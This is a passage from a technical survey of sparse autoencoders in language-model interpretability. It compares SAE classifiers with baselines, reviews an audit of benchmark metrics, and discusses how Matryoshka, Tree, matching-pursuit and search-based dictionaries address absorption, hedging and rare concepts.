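They also tested eight tasks where the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and the SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one task, classifiers trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences were tested on French translations. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, and it did not fire at all on the French phrase. Feature splitting might produce an English-only latent like this, and a smaller dictionary might have one that covers several languages.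 But they ran this test on only one dictionary, with about 131,000 latents, so the result can't show whether dictionary size caused the failure.

Some other studies have reported that SAE classifiers beat simple baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the disagreement, which is that the SAE classifiers used more of the text than the baselines did. On 60 of their tasks, they let SAE classifiers use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. The share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines were still using only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that also used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

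Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported better results for SAEs on safety-related tasks. They used whole texts, entire dictionaries and latents reduced to on or off, while their baselines used only one token. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, caution that the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in their data and in how they chose latents. The positive results can therefore still be interpreted in more than one way, but SAEs have not yet shown a consistent advantage over equally well-designed ordinary classifiers.

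Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar negative result on a safety-related classification task in 2025. The team announced in the title of its report that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

SAEs have also given poor results when used to steer a model towards a known concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark, CLaS-Bench, which tests methods for making Llama 3.1 8B respond in a chosen language. One simple method adds the average difference between activations in two conditions to the model's activations. It scored 84.5 when applied directly and 42.3 when applied through an SAE. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

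### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

Training a classifier requires labels, so someone must already know which concept to look for. Peng and others argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, where they compete with methods designed for the task. On this view, SAEs could still be useful for exploration despite the negative results above.

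Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples that partly support this. The first came from CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent in the million-latent SAE seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but it also fired on many sentences labelled grammatical, most of which turned out to contain errors. The researchers then had three large language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from the CoLA label for 25% of them.

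The researchers later found that logistic regression on the original activations would have led to the same discovery, since most of its disagreements with the labels were also label errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent agreed with the language models considerably more often than the logistic regression, probably because the regression was trained on the faulty labels, while the autoencoder learned the latent without any labels.

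The second example was distinguishing human text from text written by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to full stops had a surprisingly high AUROC of 0.82 because of a flaw in the data. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The researchers also found this flaw using logistic regression, when they ran the classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most to punctuation.

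In both cases the SAE gave the researchers the idea, though a simpler method could have done so too. The SAE still had practical advantages, because its latents already had descriptions and it separated several possible explanations that a single classifier would have combined.

A wide dictionary should be more useful for exploration than for classification. A latent that misses one case in 20 can still reveal that a concept exists, and a dictionary with more latents gives researchers more concepts to notice. The grammar latent came from the widest dictionary in the study, but this one example can't show that a narrower dictionary would have lacked it.

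### Which scores separate good SAEs from damaged ones

The claim that wider SAEs are worse depends on what the benchmark scores measure. Chanin audited six measures from SAEBench in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). One is sae-probes, an improved version of sparse probing that uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five. Another is RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a thing without altering others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

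In one part of the audit, Chanin damaged a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents in two ways. In the first, he shuffled the decoder directions, so each latent fired on the same tokens as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the second, he replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same.

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
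|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (5 latents) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes (5 latents) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP (10 latents) | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three measures depend only on when latents fire, so they could not detect the shuffled decoder. They detected random weights, but the random SAE still scored about 0.74 on both probing tests, which a reader could mistake for a weak but meaningful result. The last three measures detected both kinds of damage, though TPP's result is less certain because its scores varied so much between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.029 for the original SAE).

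SCR and TPP failed at ranking working SAEs, which is harder than detecting a ruined one. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts and checked whether each score rose with the accuracy of the learned directions. For SCR with 10 latents removed, the rank correlation with accuracy was +0.65, but a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, it was −0.64, so more accurate SAEs tended to score lower. TPP with 10 latents removed had almost no correlation with accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when 500 latents were removed, as if training had made the SAEs worse.

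Sparse probing did better, with correlations between +0.48 and +0.87 for tasks involving at least one concept that the SAE was wide enough to learn. However, it could not distinguish good SAEs from very good ones, because nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks when the classifier could use 16 latents. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the six. Its scores on the same SAE varied by only about 0.2% between runs, although it was also poor at separating similar SAEs. He recommends against using SCR or TPP.

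The audit also scored two Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths from the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, so they can be compared directly. Each score is an average of five runs, and the last column gives both SAEs' standard deviations.

| Measure | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes (1 latent) | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.001, 0.001 |
| Sparse probing (1 latent) | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.004, 0.009 |
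| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.003, 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.003, 0.001 |
| SCR (10 latents) | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.009, 0.008 |
| SCR (500 latents) | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.037, 0.022 |
| TPP (10 latents) | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.015, 0.010 |
| TPP (500 latents) | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.006, 0.010 |

The wider SAE does worse than the narrower one on the probing test with five datasets but exactly as well on the test with 113, so the first result may reflect which concepts the smaller test happens to include. This agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that width hardly matters for probing.

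The fall in SCR with 10 latents removed is far too large to be noise. But the gap between the two SAEs disappears when 100 latents are removed, and at 500 the wider SAE is slightly ahead. We would expect this if the wider dictionary splits the unwanted concept across more latents without losing it. The slight lead at 500 is not evidence that the wider SAE is better, because SCR no longer tracks quality with that many latents removed. The comparison also involves only one SAE of each width, and the two may differ in L0.

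Without SCR and TPP, the case that wider SAEs are worse rests mainly on absorption. Chanin left absorption out of the audit because it measures a specific fault rather than overall quality. He also led the study that introduced it, so independent checks would be welcome. Like RAVEL, the original absorption metric checks the effect on the language model itself. It counts a word as absorbed only if removing the absorbing latent clearly lowers the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. The absorption results support the fairly narrow conclusion that latents for general concepts miss more of their cases as the dictionary grows, at least when specific words imply the concept.

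Tests with labelled concepts also put wide dictionaries at a disadvantage. The labels cover concepts such as languages, professions and sentiment, which are common enough for a small dictionary to have latents for them. A wider dictionary can improve little on these concepts and may score lower because of splitting or absorption. The tests also don't measure its latents for rare concepts, such as the uncommon chemical elements that only the larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet included. Loss recovered and automated interpretability evaluate the whole dictionary without labels, and both generally improve with width.

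## Training objectives designed to keep general concepts

Absorption reduces the number of active latents, so general latents in an ordinary SAE tend to get worse as the dictionary grows. Several research groups have therefore changed how they train SAEs instead of changing the width. The best-known result is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after Russian nesting dolls.

### The nested loss

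A Matryoshka SAE has a single dictionary, but its training loss measures how well the dictionary reconstructs activations at several sizes. For n sizes, the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first and smallest group of latents, x̂₂ adds the second group, and x̂ₙ uses the whole dictionary. Versions with a sparsity penalty apply it at every level. A latent in the first group contributes to every reconstruction, so it has to be useful without help from later latents. A latent in the last group contributes only to the full reconstruction and is free to specialise.

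The dog and labrador example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner level contains only the dog latent and the full dictionary contains both. With perpendicular directions of strength 1, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 and no allowance for shrinkage, a labrador costs:

| Code for a labrador | Full level: error + penalty | Inner level: error + penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and labrador latents both fire | 0 + 0.20 | 1 + 0.10 | 1.30 |
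| Labrador latent absorbs "dog" | 0 + 0.14 | 2 + 0 | 2.14 |

An ordinary SAE has only the full level, where absorption lowers the loss. With the inner level added, absorption raises the total loss, because if the dog latent stays off, the inner level reconstructs nothing of the labrador and its error doubles.

This protection works only between latents at different levels. If the dog and labrador latents are both in the first level, every term of the loss includes both of them, and absorption lowers the loss as much as it did before. The protection therefore depends on the number of levels and where the boundaries between them fall.

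### From 20 concepts to Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the method on 20 synthetic concepts arranged in a tree, where a child concept could appear only with its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 latents each. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing when a child was present, and the child latents' directions included part of the parent's. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with only small overlaps, and its parent latents kept firing. However, they adjusted its sparsity penalty during training using the true average number of concepts per sample, which nobody knows for a real model.

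In the model of children's stories, a wider SAE's latent for female words had stopped firing on "Lily". On the same model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily" and also a general latent that still fired on the name.

The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

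| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Relative training time | 1 | about 1.5 |

The absorption rate fell by about 90%, while variance explained fell by two percentage points. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the reconstructions, the language model predicted text about as well with either SAE, at least when more latents were active.

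The Matryoshka latents also overlapped less. In a separate comparison with 36,864 latents, the researchers trained meta-SAEs, which approximate each decoder direction as a sum of about four parts. These explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. The BatchTopK figure rose with width, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly constant. This fits the idea that nested training produces fewer latents that combine concepts, although latents for related concepts can share parts without being combinations.

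Bussmann and colleagues tested how width affects these results by comparing SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging over three sparsity levels. On almost every measure, Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed about the same as they widened, while other types often got worse. Some of this evidence comes from SCR and TPP, two concept-removal scores that Chanin's later audit found unreliable, so the absorption results are more persuasive. Adam Karvonen worked on both the comparison and the benchmark it uses, so the two aren't independent.

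*Beyond SAEs* found less advantage for Matryoshka SAEs in a separate test. It measured how well one or five latents could identify labelled concepts, using dictionaries of 12,288 latents with about 128 active. Matryoshka SAEs scored within 0.01 of TopK SAEs on two small language models. On the image model CLIP, they scored 0.42 against 0.46 for TopK SAEs with one latent, and 0.46 against 0.53 with five. These results are compatible with those of Bussmann and colleagues, who found the clearest probing advantage with fewer active latents. But they suggest that nested training doesn't improve latents for labelled concepts in every setting.

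### Hedging in the inner levels

Because the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues argue that it exchanges absorption for hedging.

We can estimate the effect using the earlier example, where 30% of samples contain another breed, 10% contain a labrador, and the best single latent has 0.30 units of "labrador" for each unit of "dog". In a two-level Matryoshka SAE, a pure dog latent is best for the full level, which has a separate labrador latent, but the mixture is still best for the inner level. If both levels count equally and we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best compromise contains about 0.16 units of "labrador". The dog latent then fires on every dog but represents each one with a small error.

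As a remedy, Chanin and colleagues multiply the loss at each level by its own weight. A lower weight on the inner level reduces hedging, and in this example a weight of 0.25 cuts the "labrador" component to about 0.07. But too low a weight brings absorption back. With λ = 0.1, full absorption again has the lower loss once the inner weight falls below about 0.065.

The researchers tested this on synthetic data with one parent concept and three equally common children. An inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. Hedging adds a positive amount of each child to the parent's encoder and absorption adds a negative amount, and at this weight the two roughly cancelled. When the children instead had probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight suited all three. At the best weight they found, 0.17, the parent latent contained a little of the most common child and partly failed to fire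 for the rarest.

The researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. They trained ten SAEs for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level roughly a third of the outermost level's weight, did better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and TPP, and absorption remained low. However, SCR scores were better with higher inner weights, which the researchers could not explain. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

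Bussmann and colleagues had also tried weighting each level by the number of latents it adds, but decided against it. This improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption. With their five standard levels, that rule would give the innermost level only a seventeenth of the outermost level's weight. Both studies can therefore be right, because a mild reduction in the inner levels' weight may help even though a steep one removes most of the protection against absorption.

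### How many levels, and where

Researchers choose the nested sizes by hand. Bussmann and colleagues compared three, five and ten levels in SAEs with about 65,000 latents, each trained on 200 million tokens. With three levels, reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions better, but absorption increased. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but reconstructions preserved the predictions less well and the latents became considerably harder to explain. We would expect this pattern if training doesn't discourage absorption within a level, because adding levels separates a larger number of general latents from their special cases.

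They also tried drawing new sizes at random for each training batch, so that no boundary was permanent. In SAEs with about 16,000 latents, this worked about as well as fixed sizes, with slightly lower scores on probing and SCR. In another variant, they prevented the larger levels from influencing what the smaller ones learned. This lowered absorption when few latents were active but worsened several other scores.

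The choice of five levels is therefore a compromise between scores on one layer of one model. It isn't an estimate of how many levels of generality the model uses, and another model or layer might need different sizes.

### Making the general latent fire

A Matryoshka SAE discourages absorption but doesn't prevent it. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) rules out one form of absorption by assigning latents to parents and setting a child latent to zero whenever its parent is off. For example, a labrador latent whose parent is the dog latent can't replace it, because turning off the dog latent would turn off the labrador latent too. Latents without a suitable parent attach to a root that is always on. The loss is nested, as in a Matryoshka SAE.

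The grouping of latents must also be learned during training. At regular intervals, the training procedure moves child latents that have been dead for more than 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated reconstruction error. A parent can accumulate error by firing often or by poorly reconstructing the inputs it fires on, so this rule probably directs more spare latents to common concepts than to rare ones.

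Cao and colleagues also show that two latents can fire together without being parent and child. In one of their own SAEs, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" seemed to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent also fired weakly on those words. Their stricter test trains a linear probe for the child's concept and checks whether both latents' decoder directions are among the five closest to the probe's. Tree SAEs had substantially more pairs that passed than Matryoshka or TopK SAEs did.

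The main comparison of Tree SAEs used GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, of which between 32 and 80 were active. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. With 6,000 latents they also had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs, but the two were about equal with 49,000, the width where absorption should be hardest to avoid. The fixed tree also left many latents dead.

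### Searching instead of encoding in one step

A concept can also be missing because the encoder fails to turn on its latent. This happened to B in the first section's example of three concepts in a plane, which left a squared error of 0.75. A matching-pursuit encoder picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats the process on what remains:

1. Latent A matches best, with a value of 1.5. Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.87).
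2. Latent B matches this remainder best, with a value of 0.75. The squared error falls to 0.19.

Further steps bring the values closer to the true strengths of 2 and 1. B now appears in the result, even though the dictionary has not changed.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs that use a matching pursuit encoder with ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. The test data came from a 20-concept tree, adapted from Bussmann and colleagues' example, in which sibling concepts could have overlapping directions. Ordinary SAEs absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children separate but pushed sibling directions too far apart. Matching pursuit SAEs recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations when siblings overlapped little or moderately, but did worse when they overlapped strongly.

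On four image models, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. In models trained on pictures and captions together, they also found more latents that responded to both, while ordinary SAEs tended to learn separate latents for each. Learning one latent for both is a different way to repair a general concept that an ordinary dictionary had split.

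The results for language models are much less favourable. On GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues found that matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but more absorption and splitting than ordinary TopK SAEs. In the *Beyond SAEs* probing tests with five latents, matching pursuit scored highest of the seven methods on both image models and lowest on both language models. Costa and colleagues say they did not intend the matching-pursuit SAE as a superior design, and that its assumptions may suit some kinds of concept badly. Each choice of latent is also final, so an early mistake affects every later step.

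*Beyond SAEs* uses a more thorough search that considers all latents together. Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no trained encoder and repeats three steps during training:

1. For each activation, it searches for the latent values that minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty.
2. It keeps the same active latents but recalculates their values without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage.
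3. It updates the decoder directions to reduce the error, with an extra penalty when latents that fire together point in very similar directions.

The paper also tested adding a search only after training. It replaced only the encoders of ordinary SAEs trained on synthetic data. All concepts in the data were equally common, and each sample contained about 60 of them. The last two columns below give the correlation between the latents' values and the true strengths of the concepts.

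| SAE | True concepts | Similarity of directions | Original encoder | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| ReLU | about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TopK | about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| TopK | about 12,000 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A better search recovered most of what the encoder had missed when the dictionary was nearly right, but hardly helped when the dictionary was wrong. This may be one reason Engels and colleagues gained so little from applying a search to a finished Gemma Scope SAE.

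Vafaii and colleagues give a mathematical reason to avoid one-step encoders. They consider concepts that are independently present or absent, with some random noise in the activation. If a concept's direction partly overlaps another's, a single weighted sum of the activation's coordinates isn't enough to calculate the exact probability that the concept is present. That probability depends on which other concepts are present, just as wet grass is weaker evidence that a sprinkler was on once we know it has rained. Their BeFOND method takes this into account.

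Better inference alone doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. In ConSDL, for example, a labrador latent that has absorbed "dog" reconstructs labradors exactly, so changing it wouldn't reduce the error. The penalty on similar directions doesn't apply either, because the dog and labrador latents never fire together. A search more directly helps with latents that should fire but don't because of interference.

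These searches also take more computation. The ConSDL paper tests the method only on fairly small models, so its benefits for models with billions of parameters are unknown.

### Reusing the same general latents

Nested training doesn't guarantee that two runs find the same general latents. *Beyond SAEs* clustered the latents of CLIP dictionaries by direction and checked whether different random seeds gave clusters of similar sizes. With 12,288 latents, the rank correlation between runs was 0.95 for ConSDL but 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs. Across image and language models, ReLU and TopK SAEs were also more consistent than the other ordinary types in when and how strongly their latents fired.

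Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to keep a stable set by passing it from one training run to the next. They began with a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B that the SAEBench project had released publicly, and repeated this cycle:

1. Score each latent in the smallest level by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to its decoder direction.
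2. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
3. Copy those latents' encoder weights into a new SAE and freeze them.
4. Train everything else from scratch, including all the decoder directions.

After seven cycles, 197 latents appeared in both of the last two selected sets. New SAEs built around these latents did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench scores. The method's contribution is to choose latents by their effect on the language model, which reconstruction error measures only indirectly.

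The core latents may be less stable than their survival across cycles suggests. Freezing a latent's encoder weights makes it much more likely to be useful again in the next cycle, so selecting it again is weaker evidence of stability than finding the same latent in an independent run. The scoring also favours common concepts. The suggested summary of each latent's scores is their 99th percentile across tokens, which is zero for any latent that fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens. Distillation with that setting therefore can't select a latent for a rare concept, though it can preserve general ones.

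### General concepts and rare concepts

Most of the evidence for nested objectives concerns general concepts that an ordinary SAE could already represent at some width. For example, widening an ordinary SAE damages its first-letter latents, and a Matryoshka SAE largely prevents this. This evidence doesn't show that a Matryoshka SAE finds rare concepts that an ordinary SAE of the same width lacks, and its slightly lower variance explained doesn't suggest it either.

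Bussmann and colleagues came closest to testing coverage when they used small models trained only on chess or the board game Othello. Researchers can list many facts about a board position in advance, then check how well an SAE's latents match them and whether the latents are enough to reconstruct the board. Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage on either measure, although board positions may not have the kind of hierarchy that nested training was designed to preserve. With more than about 150 active latents, the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse, perhaps because the chess model's activations have only 512 coordinates.

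The evidence on rare concepts comes mainly from the search-based methods. The synthetic tests in *Beyond SAEs* included up to 12,288 concepts, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law in some tests. ConSDL recovered nearly all the directions and strengths in every setting, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. But the rarest concepts in the hardest setting still appeared roughly once in 2,000 samples. That is about as often as the rarest concepts in SynthSAEBench, and far more often than rare concepts in a language model.

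On CLIP, ConSDL learned about 9,000 latents that reappeared across seeds, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. At least some of the additional latents were narrower versions of familiar concepts. The ReLU SAE had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had several, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Quadrupling both ConSDL's dictionary size and the number of active latents allowed turned one latent for golden retrievers into six related ones for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. The ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes. The finer latents may describe real visual details, but someone who wants a single latent for golden retrievers might prefer the older methods.

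BeFOND may also help dictionaries learn rare concepts, because its updates are designed to keep rarity from slowing learning. At a width of 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it matched the sparse-probing score of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs after about 6 million training tokens, less than a thousandth of their 8 billion. This reduction matters for rare concepts because Anthropic estimated the training they require by assuming that each concept needs a fixed number of examples. But the probing tasks cover mostly common concepts, and a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably not appear at all in 6 million. A more direct test would be to repeat Anthropic's search for London boroughs and chemical elements with ordinary, nested and search-based dictionaries of the same width.
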